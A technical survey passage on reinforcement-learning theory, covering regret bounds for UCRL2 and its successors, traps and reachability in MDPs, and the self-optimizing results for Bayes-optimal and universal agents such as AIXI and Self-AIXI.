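The diameter D limits how much the values that UCRL2 computes can differ between states. Let u(s) be the highest total reward attainable in i steps from s in the optimistic planning problem. Because the true MDP is among the plausible ones, an agent in this problem can travel from any state s′ to any other state s″ in at most D steps on average, then follow the best plan from there. It misses at most D rewards on average during the journey, each no greater than 1, so u(s′) is at least u(s″) − D. Since this holds for every pair of states, no two values differ by more than D.

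An error in the transition probabilities therefore costs at most the size of the error times a quantity of order D. At each visit, the error is of order √(S/N(s, a)), leaving out logarithms. The sum of 1/√N over all visits to one pair of state and action is of order √N. There are SA pairs and T visits in all, and the total is greatest if the visits are spread evenly, which gives √(SAT). Multiplying the three factors yields

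D · √S · √(SAT) = DS√(AT).

The regret per step thus goes to zero, but the bound is uninformative for a long time. Regret can never exceed T, and with δ = 0.05, the bound for the lock is larger than T until about step 650 million.

If the best policy's gain exceeds the second-best gain by a gap g, UCRL2 also has expected regret of order D²S²A · ln(T)/g, plus a term that does not depend on T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the smallest possible constant in front of ln T is at most 16SAD³/g², so it is finite in every communicating MDP.

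### A lower bound for every algorithm

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. If S and A are at least 10, D ≥ 20 log_A S and T ≥ DSA, then every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some MDP with these parameters.

The MDP consists of many copies of a pair of states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. In the reward-0 state, every action leads to the reward-1 state with probability 4/D, except for one action in one copy, which does so with probability 4/D + ε. The agent falls back from the reward-1 state with probability 4/D. Detecting the better action takes on the order of 1/(Dε²) tries per action, and there are about SA actions to test. If ε is about √(SA/(DT)), the tests take about T steps in total, so the agent can't finish them in time. Until it finds the better action, it loses about εD in reward per step, which adds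 up to about √(DSAT) over T steps.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(DS). *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduces the upper bound to √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, by using confidence limits that are narrower where outcomes vary less. Little of the gap remains when every action in the MDP has only a few possible outcomes.

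### What a trap does to an optimistic agent

Suppose that, in the two-state example with the action "quit", which leads from state 2 to an absorbing state 3 with reward 0, state 2 now gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. No policy gets from state 3 to state 2, so the expected travel time and the diameter are infinite, and the upper bound is vacuous. The proof fails where it compares values, because in i steps an agent can collect 0.9i starting from state 2 but nothing starting from state 3, and this difference grows without bound.

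UCRL2 also has a problem here because it assumes that an untried action gives a reward of 1 and leads to whichever state looks best. After roughly 5,000 visits to "stay" in state 2, the highest plausible reward for staying falls below 1. If the agent still has not tried "quit" by then, its optimistic plan will soon include it. By the time the agent has the data to reject "quit", it can no longer do so, and it loses 0.9 per step forever.

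An agent that never quits would avoid this loss, but it would lose 0.1 per step forever if state 3 gave a reward of 1. As in the heaven and hell example, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two cases. Zurek and Chen (2024) therefore call low regret trivially impossible for an agent that learns from a single run in a general MDP (*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*).

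### From diameter to bias span

A finite diameter is a stronger condition than regret bounds need, because an agent has no reason to travel to a bad state. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, replace the diameter by the span of the bias, which is the largest difference between the relative values u(s) in the optimality equation:

H = max over s of u(s) − min over s of u(s).

The span H measures how much total reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state rather than the best. In the lock, the optimal policy earns one reward every 11 steps, and H is 10/11, while D is 10. An agent sent back from position 9 needs nine steps to return there but loses less than one unit of reward.

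Bartlett and Tewari prove that the span H is at most the one-way diameter, which is the longest expected time to reach the state with the highest relative value from any other state. The one-way diameter is in turn at most D. Their example shows that these three quantities can differ widely. State 1 gives reward 1 − α, and one of its actions leads to state 2 with probability ε. State 2 gives reward 1 and has no exit. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the span is 10 and the one-way diameter is 100. D is infinite because the agent can never return to state 1, although it has no need to, since state 2 gives the higher reward.

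Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm REGAL chooses among the plausible MDPs by maximizing the optimal gain minus a multiple of the span. This penalty makes the agent less inclined to believe that a distant state has enormous value. If the agent has a suitable upper bound on the span, its regret in weakly communicating MDPs is of order HS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, with that bound in place of H. Bartlett and Tewari also give a version that doesn't need the bound, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric later found a serious flaw in its proof.

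The assumption of weak communication excludes traps here. Zurek and Chen point out that every finite MDP has a finite span, including those with traps, so a finite span alone would not exclude them.

### States that the agent can never reach

An MDP can have an infinite diameter merely because its designer listed impossible states. In a standard taxi simulation, for example, the state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations never occur. UCRL2 plans as if each of these unseen states gave the maximum reward and every action had some small chance of leading there. It therefore never stops searching for them, and its regret grows linearly, although this failure, unlike quitting, does no permanent damage.

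As a remedy, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) propose an algorithm called TUCRL in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching an unvisited state, TUCRL assumes for now that the action can't lead to one from there. The threshold rises with t, so the algorithm keeps reconsidering this assumption. The regret is of order D_C · √(Γ_C S_C AT), plus a term for the early phase that grows only logarithmically with T, where the subscript C restricts each quantity to the part of the MDP in which all states can reach one another. In the taxi simulation, TUCRL learned while UCRL2's regret kept growing linearly.

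Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as efficient in any finite MDP, but they assume that the agent starts in a communicating part. In their version for multichain MDPs, the agent must be able to return to the starting state from every state it can reach. This allows traps that the agent cannot reach, but rules out "quit" as well as heaven and hell.

They also show that not knowing which states are reachable can increase regret. In state x, one action gives an average reward of 1/2. Another leads with probability ε to state y, where the agent can earn an average of 1. If ε is 0, this second action earns nothing, and the agent can try it only about ln T times in T steps if its regret is to stay logarithmic. If ε is really 0.01, an agent that explores this rarely will typically need about e¹⁰⁰ steps to discover y, and it loses half a unit of reward at each step until then. An algorithm that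 finds y in time polynomial in 1/ε therefore can't have logarithmic regret when y is unreachable.

### Returning without seeing the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent's observations may not reveal the state, so the agent can't plan a route back to a particular state or check that it has arrived. Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour deal with this in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (2005). Their agent uses an approximate reset, a way of acting that makes the probability of being in each state nearly independent of where the agent was before.

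Random play can serve as a reset. In the two-state example with reliable actions, one random choice between "stay" and "move" leaves the agent in each state with probability 1/2, wherever it started. In larger communicating MDPs, the effect of the starting state fades as the agent keeps acting at random. If the chain is periodic, the agent can also randomize the number of steps. It can then test one policy, reset, test another, and compare the results as if both tests had begun in the same place.

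Even-Dar and colleagues obtain near-optimal average reward in connected POMDPs in this way. One of their algorithms takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon of an optimal policy but does not depend on the number of hidden states. Connectedness is essential because, in the example with "quit", random play eventually leads to state 3. The reset would still technically work, but every later test would start in the trap.

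### Judging the agent from its current state

Some guarantees for finite MDPs need no reachability assumption because they don't compare the agent with a policy that avoided its mistakes. Kakade's thesis *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) counts the steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. This number can be finite even if the MDP has traps.

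To see why, assume geometric discounting and call a state-action pair known once the agent has tried it m times, for some large m. If an optimistic agent is unlikely to reach an unknown pair within its effective horizon, its model is accurate wherever its plan is likely to lead, so the plan is nearly optimal. If it is likely to reach one, it will probably gain a new visit to an unknown pair. Each of the SA pairs allows at most m such visits, for a total of mSA, which limits the number of steps on which the plan isn't nearly optimal. Pairs that the agent can no longer reach don't matter, because they can't affect its future reward.

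A related measure adds up the shortfalls instead of counting them. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, study the γ-regret, which is the sum over all steps of

(1 − γ) · V(sₜ) − rₜ,

where V(sₜ) is the highest expected discounted sum of rewards from the agent's current state. In the heaven-and-hell example, a wrong first action gives a total γ-regret of 1, however long the run.

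Jaksch and colleagues prefer to compare the agent with an optimal policy on that policy's own path. They note that if regret is instead measured from the states the agent visits, then with a discount factor of 0, an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has no regret, although it may never reach the states with the best rewards. They also find it odd to discount future rewards but weight the regret at every step equally.

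In a weakly communicating MDP, (1 − γ) · V(s) differs from the optimal gain by at most (1 − γ)H in every state. With γ = 1 − 1/T, these differences add up to at most H over T steps. Zamir and colleagues use this to convert a bound on γ-regret into a bound on ordinary regret.

### Recent bounds and the use of simulators

For an agent that learns from one continuous run in a weakly communicating MDP, the best possible order of regret is √(HSAT), up to logarithms. The lower bound that Bartlett and Tewari sketched, which puts the one-way diameter outside the square root, therefore can't be correct. Several algorithms attain the order √(HSAT), but some do so only after a very long time. Before the work of Zamir and colleagues, the best algorithm that was practical to compute needed about H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, which is about 10⁵⁶ when H = 10, S = 10 and A = 2. Zamir and colleagues reduce this to HS³A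 steps, or 20,000 in the same example, if the agent knows H in advance. Both step counts leave out constants and logarithms.

Without that knowledge, their algorithm has additional regret of order H²S³A, and they prove that no algorithm can bring this term below H²SA. In a deterministic MDP, their method's regret hardly grows with T. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* also proves regret bounds for weakly communicating MDPs where the agent must satisfy constraints as well as collect reward. It leaves the multichain case open because a policy its proof depends on may not exist there.

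Results for multichain MDPs usually assume a simulator, also called a generative model, which samples the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner doesn't have to reach a state to sample from it, and its errors have no consequences, so it could tell heaven from hell with a single query. In this setting, sample complexity is the number of queries needed to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the optimum from every state.

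For weakly communicating MDPs, Zurek and Chen obtain the optimal order of SAH/ε² queries. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) achieves the same order without requiring knowledge of H. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* requires order SAH²/ε² queries but does not need to estimate a model of the MDP.

| Work | MDPs covered | Source of data | Guarantee, up to constants and logarithms |
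|---|---|---|---|
| Zamir and colleagues | weakly communicating | one continuous run | regret √(HSAT) for large T |
| *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity* | weakly communicating | simulator | SAH/ε² queries |
| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* | weakly communicating | simulator | SAH²/ε² queries |
| Zurek and Chen | all finite MDPs | simulator | SA(B + H)/ε² queries |
| Yu and Heidt | all finite MDPs | simulator or many runs, with possible transitions given | convergence to the optimal gain |

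In Zurek and Chen's bound for all finite MDPs, B is an upper limit on the expected time that any deterministic stationary policy spends in transient states. Suppose that an action seems to keep the agent in a good state but leads to a trap with probability 1/1,000. An agent that keeps taking this action falls into the trap after 1,000 steps on average, so its long-run average reward is the trap's. A learner with a simulator needs about 1,000 queries to see this happen once, however small the span is. Zurek and Chen prove that some dependence on B is unavoidable, so traps increase the number of queries needed even by a learner that can't fall into them.

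## Bayes-optimal agents in classes of ergodic environments

Unlike UCRL2, a Bayes-optimal agent has no built-in optimism to make it explore. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the Bayes mixture ξ, so it tries an unfamiliar action only when it expects the information to bring in at least as much reward as the action gives up. Whether it explores enough depends on the class M of environments that it considers possible. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing in a countable class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for that class. The proof does not involve states or traps. Ergodicity is then used to show that a self-optimizing policy exists.

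### Pareto optimality

Let Uₘ(π, ν) be the expected total reward of policy π over m steps in environment ν. The mixture gives every history the weighted average of its probabilities in the candidate environments, so expected totals average in the same way:

Uₘ(π, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · Uₘ(π, ν).

The Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ maximizes value in the mixture, which is the prior-weighted sum of a policy's values in the environments of M. If another policy earned at least as much as π_ξ in every environment of M and strictly more in one, it would have a higher value in the mixture, because all the prior weights are positive. This is impossible, so π_ξ is Pareto-optimal for any class M.

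Pareto-optimality is a weak property. In the heaven-and-hell example, an agent that first takes action *a* does better in one environment, and an agent that first takes action *b* does better in the other. Both agents are Pareto-optimal, but each ends up in hell in one of the two environments.

Hutter also proves a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality. If another policy earns d less than π_ξ in only one environment λ, it can earn at most d · w(λ)/w(η) more than π_ξ in any other environment η. With AIXI's prior weights, this gain is at most d/1,024 if the shortest program for η is ten bits shorter than the one for λ, but it can be as much as 1,024d if the program is ten bits longer. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore do badly in a complex environment even when giving up a little reward in a simple one would have prevented this.

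### From one good policy to the Bayes-optimal one

Let μ be the true environment and π̃ any policy at all, which will serve as a competitor. Hutter's value-difference lemma bounds the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy by that of the competitor:

Rₘ(π_ξ, μ) ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ_ν w(ν) · Rₘ(π̃, ν).

The proof takes two steps. Regret is never negative, so one term of a weighted sum is at most the whole sum:

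w(μ) · Rₘ(π_ξ, μ) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) · Rₘ(π_ξ, ν).

The right-hand side equals the weighted average of the best informed totals, minus Uₘ(π_ξ, ξ). If we put π̃ in place of π_ξ, the first part stays the same and the second can't increase, because no policy has a higher total in ξ than π_ξ. Hence

Σ_ν w(ν) · Rₘ(π_ξ, ν) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) · Rₘ(π̃, ν),

and dividing by w(μ) gives the lemma.

Suppose M has 100 environments with equal weights, and the competitor loses an average of 0.0001 per step in each of them. The Bayes-optimal agent then loses at most 0.01 per step in the true environment. This bound is 100 times larger because, in the worst case, the agent loses nothing in the other 99 environments and all its loss falls in the true one.

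Suppose that there is a competitor for each lifespan m, and that in every environment of M the competitor's average loss per step goes to zero as m grows. In a finite class, the weighted average of these losses also goes to zero. In an infinite class, for any ε > 0, choose finitely many environments that carry all but ε of the prior weight. The others contribute at most ε to the weighted average, because no average loss exceeds 1. Once m is large enough, the losses in the chosen environments are all below ε, so the weighted average is at most 2ε. By the lemma, the Bayes-optimal agent's average loss in μ also goes to zero, since w(μ) is a fixed positive number.

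This proves the theorem for average reward. The condition is also necessary, because if the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing, then a self-optimizing policy exists.

One weakness is that the agent must know its lifespan in advance, and each lifespan has its own Bayes-optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't describe a single agent that improves indefinitely. Hutter warns that letting the horizon recede as the agent ages, for example by planning up to step k² at step k, can make it perform very poorly. He uses discounting instead.

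### Why ergodic MDPs qualify

To apply the theorem to ergodic MDPs, Hutter needs a competitor that learns in all of them. It can be crude, because it is needed only for the proof. His competitor acts at random for k₀ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from what it has seen, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

The loss has two sources. The random phase costs at most k₀ of the m possible rewards, or k₀/m per step. The estimates have errors of order 1/√k₀, and the resulting policy loses about as much per step. A longer random phase increases the first loss and reduces the second. They are equal when k₀/m = 1/√k₀, which gives k₀ = m^(2/3) and a total loss of order m^(−1/3). With m = 1,000,000 and all constants set to 1, the figures are:

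| Random steps k₀ | Loss from exploring, k₀/m | Loss from errors, 1/√k₀ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

A lifespan a thousand times as long would reduce the total by a factor of ten.

Ergodicity enters in the claim that the errors shrink as 1/√k₀. This requires the number of observations of each transition to grow in proportion to k₀, and random play ensures that only if it keeps returning to every state. With N states, A actions and smallest nonzero transition probability p, Hutter's bound on the expected number of observations is

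(k₀/N) · (p/A)^N.

Without ergodicity, the agent might enter part of the MDP that it can't leave and learn nothing more about the rest.

The argument relies on ergodicity a second time, although Hutter's sketch leaves this implicit. Random play leaves the agent in an arbitrary state, while the informed policy has been acting well from the first step. In a communicating MDP, the total reward lost by starting from a worse state is finite, so it becomes negligible when divided by m.

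The table omits constants that can be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions and deterministic transitions, the bound for k₀ = 10,000 is 10,000/10,240, so it guarantees an average of just under one observation per transition.

However, the lemma applies to any competitor, so a better competitor gives a better result. Up to logarithmic factors, UCRL2's regret bound implies an average loss of order 1/√m, which is 0.001 for a million steps with constants again set to 1. In a finite class of communicating MDPs, the Bayes-optimal agent also achieves this rate. It doesn't need built-in confidence sets or optimism, because it could not have the highest expected reward in the mixture if it explored much less effectively than UCRL2.

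Hutter lists bandits, classification tasks and processes with independent, identically distributed outcomes as special cases of ergodic MDPs. He also says that some classes beyond MDPs admit self-optimizing policies, including certain partially observable MDPs, repeated games and prediction problems. Legg and Hutter (2004) returned to ergodic MDPs in a separate technical report, *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies*.

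A mixture of MDPs is not itself an MDP, because the probability of the next state depends on everything the agent has learned so far. The Bayes-optimal agent for a class of MDPs can therefore choose different actions in the same state early and late in its lifetime.

### Discounted reward and the agent's own history

With discounting, the lemma applies after every history h, and the posterior weights w(ν | h) take the place of the prior weights. Write L(π, ν, h) for the shortfall V_opt(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h), and let π̃ₖ be a competitor that takes over at step k. Then

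L(π_ξ, μ, h) ≤ (1/w(μ | h)) · Σ_ν w(ν | h) · L(π̃ₖ, ν, h).

The divisor now changes with time. If the posterior weight of the truth drifted towards zero, the bound would be useless even against an excellent competitor. To show that this doesn't happen, Hutter considers the ratio

z = ξ(h)/μ(h) = w(μ)/w(μ | h),

which grows when the weight of the truth shrinks. If the true environment generates the next percept e after action a, the expected value of the next ratio is

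Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [ξ(h)ξ(e | h, a)] / [μ(h)μ(e | h, a)] = z · Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) ≤ z,

where the sums run over the percepts that are possible in μ. The ratio is never negative and doesn't increase on average, and a standard theorem on such processes (supermartingales) says that it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The weight of the truth therefore stays above some positive level. Since z starts at 1, a related inequality also gives a number: the probability that the weight ever falls below a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1 per cent.

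Unlike the average-reward version, this version also requires the competitor to do well when it takes over after the actions that the Bayes-optimal agent has actually taken. These actions are hard to predict, so in practice one has to prove that the competitor does well after every action history.

This matters in the two versions of the "quit" example, where staying in state 2 gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the absorbing state gives either 1 or 0. An agent that quits immediately is asymptotically optimal in both versions, because every policy earns the same reward from then on. But a Bayes-optimal agent that considers the two equally likely never quits, since staying gives 0.9 per step and quitting gives an expected 0.5. It learns nothing about the absorbing state by staying, so it never finds out whether quitting would have been better. No competitor that takes over in state 2 can do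 well in both environments, so the premise fails on the Bayes-optimal agent's history, even though the agent that quits satisfies it on its own history.

In an ergodic MDP, Hutter's competitor satisfies the premise on every history because it ignores everything that happened before it takes over at step k. It explores at random for a while and then exploits what it learned from that exploration. Every state is still reachable at step k, whatever the Bayes-optimal agent did earlier.

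But the competitor now has to pay for a new round of exploration at every k, and this cost must vanish as k grows. It does if

γₖ₊₁/γₖ → 1,

which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. (One line of Hutter's proof has this ratio going to infinity, evidently a misprint.) Any fixed number of steps then carries a vanishing share of the remaining discount weight. The exploration phase can therefore grow with k, as long as it grows slowly enough. With γₖ = 1/k², a phase of n steps costs about n/k, so at k = 1,000,000 the figures are about the same as in the table, with k in place of m.

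With geometric discounting, the ratio is always γ, and a phase of n steps carries a fraction 1 − γⁿ of the remaining discount weight at any age. The competitor either explores briefly and learns little or explores for long and loses much of its value, so its shortfall never goes to zero.

### A bandit player that gives up

The optimality result can fail without a growing horizon. A Bayes-optimal agent with a geometric discount can settle on a suboptimal arm of a bandit forever, even though a bandit has only one state and no traps.

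Suppose that arm 1 always pays 0.5. Arm 2 pays either 1 or 0, and it pays 1 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The player starts with even odds between good and bad and has a discount factor of 0.99. Each win on arm 2 multiplies the odds that it is good by 3/2, and each miss multiplies them by 2/3. Arm 1 provides no information about arm 2, so once the player prefers arm 1, the odds stop changing and the player never returns to arm 2.

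To find when this happens, consider a plan to play arm 2 until the misses have gained one on the wins, and then to switch to arm 1. Let x be the expected discount factor at the time of the switch if the arm is good. The first play is a miss with probability 0.4, and after a win the player has to lose ground twice, so

x = 0.99 · (0.4 + 0.6x²), which gives x ≈ 0.637.

If the arm is bad, the two probabilities swap and the result is 0.956. In normalized value, the plan gains 0.1 · (1 − 0.637) ≈ 0.0363 if the arm is good and loses 0.1 · (1 − 0.956) ≈ 0.0044 if it is bad. The plan is worth following if the odds that the arm is good are above 0.0044/0.0363, or about 0.122, and longer plans require higher odds.

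When misses lead hits by five, the odds that arm 2 is good are (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.132, and the player keeps playing it. At a lead of six, the odds are 0.088 and the player stops. If the arm is good, misses still reach a lead of six at some point with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. The player then loses 0.1 per step forever, even though it could return to arm 2 at any time.

With a discount factor of 0.999, the player gives up only at a lead of eleven, and the probability of abandoning a good arm falls to about 1.2 per cent. This probability is positive for every fixed discount factor below 1. If the horizon keeps growing, the odds at which the player gives up keep falling, so it eventually returns to an arm it had abandoned.

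Some policies avoid this failure under geometric discounting. One such policy tries a random arm with a probability that falls to zero slowly enough that the trials never stop. Its value converges to the optimum on its own history. This doesn't help the Bayes-optimal player, whose history contains no further data about arm 2 after it gives up on that arm. Ergodicity ensures that an agent can go back and gather more data, and a growing horizon makes it worthwhile to do so.

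Hutter states that geometric discounting does not allow self-optimizing policies for ergodic MDPs. As far as he knew, his result for discounts with a growing horizon was new even for bandits.

### Uncountable classes, slow rates and AIXI

There are uncountably many ergodic MDPs, so no prior can give each of them a positive weight. The lemma divides by the prior weight of the true environment, so it covers only countable classes, such as the ergodic MDPs with rational or computable transition probabilities. These come arbitrarily close to every ergodic MDP. Hutter adds that most of his results, including the one for ergodic MDPs, hold in some form for continuous families under mild conditions.

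For a finite class of ergodic MDPs, the theorem guarantees convergence at a rate of order m^(−1/3), but for an infinite class it guarantees convergence without a rate. The constant in the rate differs between environments and can be arbitrarily large, because an infinite class may contain MDPs with arbitrarily small transition probabilities. Suppose the i-th environment has weight 2^(−i) and the competitor's average loss there is 2^(2^i) · m^(−1/3), capped at 1. The weighted average loss is then about 0.31 after a million steps and about 0.13 after a trillion. Constants that grow faster with i would slow convergence further.

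Even in a finite class, dividing by w(μ) greatly weakens the bound. If the weighted loss is m^(−1/3) and the true environment has a prior weight of 0.001, the bound is vacuous until m exceeds a billion. For a weight of 2^(−100), which AIXI's prior would give to an environment with a 100-bit program, m has to exceed about 10^90.

The theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI, because AIXI's environment class includes the heaven and hell environments and therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise. Hutter accepts that no universal agent can be self-optimizing in general.

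The theorem doesn't imply that AIXI is self-optimizing whenever its true environment is an ergodic MDP, because the theorem's premise concerns every environment that the agent considers possible. The result for ergodic MDPs applies to an agent whose prior gives all its weight to them. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of the weight is on environments where the competitor loses 1 per step. The competitor's weighted loss then never falls below 0.01, and dividing it by the weight of the true environment gives the bound on the agent's loss. The bound levels off at 0.02 for a true environment of weight 0.5, but at 10 for one of weight 0.001, which is uninformative because an average loss can't exceed 1. With an unfavourable prior, the possibility of a hell can keep AIXI from exploring an environment that has none.

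A positive prior weight on the true environment guarantees only that the agent learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) therefore states too broadly that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has nonzero prior probability. The bandit player is a counterexample, since it gave the true environment a prior weight of one half.

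### Self-AIXI

Results for later universal agents keep the premise of Hutter's theorem, sometimes with additions. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, propose Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning. It has a mixture ζ over policies as well as the mixture ξ over environments, and it updates the weights in ζ by Bayes' rule as it observes its own actions. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward in ξ, assuming that it will afterwards act as ζ predicts. It therefore improves on its predicted behaviour one action at a time, and the updates to ζ incorporate each improvement.

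Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing under two conditions. The first is Hutter's, that some sequence of competitors π̃ₜ does well throughout the class. The second concerns the self-model:

V(ζ, ξ, h) ≥ V(π̃ₜ, ξ, h) − εₜ for every history h, with εₜ → 0.

In words, the behaviour the agent predicts for itself must be almost as good in the mixture as the competitor's. The proof follows the lemma, with one extra line that compares Self-AIXI with the competitor through ζ.

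Catt and colleagues cite ergodic MDPs as a class that satisfies the first condition, but they have found no interesting classes of environments and policies that satisfy both. They also define value with geometric discounting, under which Hutter's proof for ergodic MDPs fails, and they acknowledge that there may be no widely recognized class with self-optimizing policies under this discount. Their theorem is valid as a conditional statement but so far has no worked example. Their experiments don't provide one, because the test agents also took random actions, with a probability that started at 0.2 and decayed toward zero. Hayashi and Takahashi, who add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that rewards keeping many options open, adopt the self-optimizing property under the original conditions without identifying a class that meets them.

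Catt and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, assuming that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies over which ζ is a mixture. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the original proof did not construct such a class. They construct one using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let programs make consistent predictions about programs that consult the same device.

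They leave open the theorem's other requirement, which Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy. It compares the agent's expected shortfall from Bayes-optimal value after its own next action with its expected shortfall after the worst alternative. The second must be less than 1/γ times the first, so for γ = 0.99 it can be only about 1 per cent larger. This is demanding because an agent that learns from its own behaviour has little evidence about how it would act after actions it never takes. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the requirement holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of policy and environment classes.

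*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a counterexample to convergence for agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. For a suitable choice of the universal computer that defines the prior, there is a computable environment in which such an agent never converges to the agent that plans without limit. In particular, Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI, even if its own policy is in the class.

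Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the off-policy requirement by having the agent take a random action with a small, constant probability. With this change, they prove that Self-AIXI's value eventually stays within ε of the optimum on its own history. They prove the same for their own agent, AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. AIQI still needs a grain of truth, meaning that its class of predictors must contain the true distribution of the rewards that its own policy will bring. Reflective oracles can again supply such a class. Kim and Lee also show that AIQI is not necessarily self-optimizing, which they describe as roughly asymptotic optimality on histories that another policy may have produced.

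## Recoverable and value-stable environments without Markov states

The proof for ergodic MDPs works because an agent can return to any state and try again. If percepts depend on the whole history, no state ever recurs, so a proof that learning is possible can't rely on returning to one. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) observe that an agent doesn't need to return to an earlier state if it can regain its earlier level of reward. Their longer 2008 paper adds a weaker condition and a result for environments with traps.

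### Explorable and recoverable environments

Both papers judge an agent by its average reward over an infinite run. The running average may never settle, so they distinguish the upper average, the highest level it keeps coming back to, from the lower average, the lowest such level. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, in blocks that double in length, the upper average is 2/3 and the lower average is 1/3.

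An environment is explorable if some policy's average reward converges with probability 1 to a fixed number V*, and no policy has an upper average above V*. It is upper explorable if some policy has a fixed upper average that no other policy exceeds. An environment that produces the sequence above, whatever the agent does, is upper explorable but not explorable. If a coin toss at the start decides whether all rewards are 1 or 0, the environment is neither, because no policy's average is a fixed number.

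An upper explorable environment is recoverable if, after every history h that can occur in it, some policy satisfies

P(upper average = best upper average | h) = 1.

Under this condition, no finite sequence of actions puts the best average reward out of reach. The heaven-and-hell environments violate it because a wrong first action can do exactly that. The condition sets no limit on how long recovery may take, whereas Leike and colleagues' later definition for discounted reward requires the loss from past mistakes to shrink to zero as time goes on.

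### Value-stability

For an agent that must keep experimenting, the reward lost in each recovery also matters. Ryabko and Hutter explain their stronger condition, value-stability, by comparing two people in the same environment. Person A has acted badly up to step k and then learns what the environment is and how to act in it. Person B has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can catch up with B except for a loss that is small compared with k.

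Let r\*ᵢ be B's reward at step i and rᵢ be A's. An explorable environment is value-stable if, for every k and every history h of the steps before k, A has a policy such that for all n and all ε > 0

P( (r\*ₖ + … + r\*ₖ₊ₙ) − (rₖ + … + rₖ₊ₙ) > d(k, ε) + εn | h ) ≤ φ(n, ε).

The left-hand side is the probability that A falls behind B by more than a certain allowance between steps k and k + n. B's rewards r\*ᵢ are fixed numbers whose average converges to V\*. We can think of them as the expected rewards of an optimal policy.

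The first part of the allowance, d(k, ε), covers a one-off loss from the k bad steps. It must be o(k), meaning that d(k, ε)/k goes to zero as k grows. If d(k, ε) is √k, for example, A may lose 100 units of reward after 10,000 bad steps and 1,000 units after a million, so the loss per bad step falls from 0.01 to 0.001 units. The second part, εn, allows for random fluctuations and a small steady shortfall.

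The probability that A exceeds the allowance is at most φ(n, ε). The sum of φ(n, ε) over all n must be finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, A exceeds the allowance for only finitely many n. Both d and φ may differ between environments. But within one environment, φ must be the same for every history and d may depend only on the history's length, so both must allow for the worst case.

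The one-off loss does not grow with n, so for every ε > 0, A's average eventually comes within ε of B's. Every value-stable environment is therefore recoverable, but the converse is false.

### Environments that meet the condition

Every finite ergodic MDP is value-stable. In the two-state example where state 1 pays 0.4 and state 2 pays 1, even after a million steps in state 1, A loses only 0.6 in reward while moving to state 2. Ryabko and Hutter can set d to zero for ergodic MDPs because the term εn eventually exceeds any fixed loss. With ε = 0.01, it reaches 0.6 at n = 60. When transitions are random, reaching the intended state may take longer than expected, but the probability of a long delay shrinks exponentially with n.

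They prove the same for ergodic POMDPs in which every possible reward has positive probability in every state and under every action. In such an environment, rewards far apart in time are almost independent.

In sequence prediction, the agent's forecasts do not affect what it observes. Suppose each forecast gives ranges for the probabilities of the next symbol, and the reward is 1 if the forecast is correct and 0 otherwise. An agent that learns the true distribution can forecast correctly from then on, so recovery is immediate.

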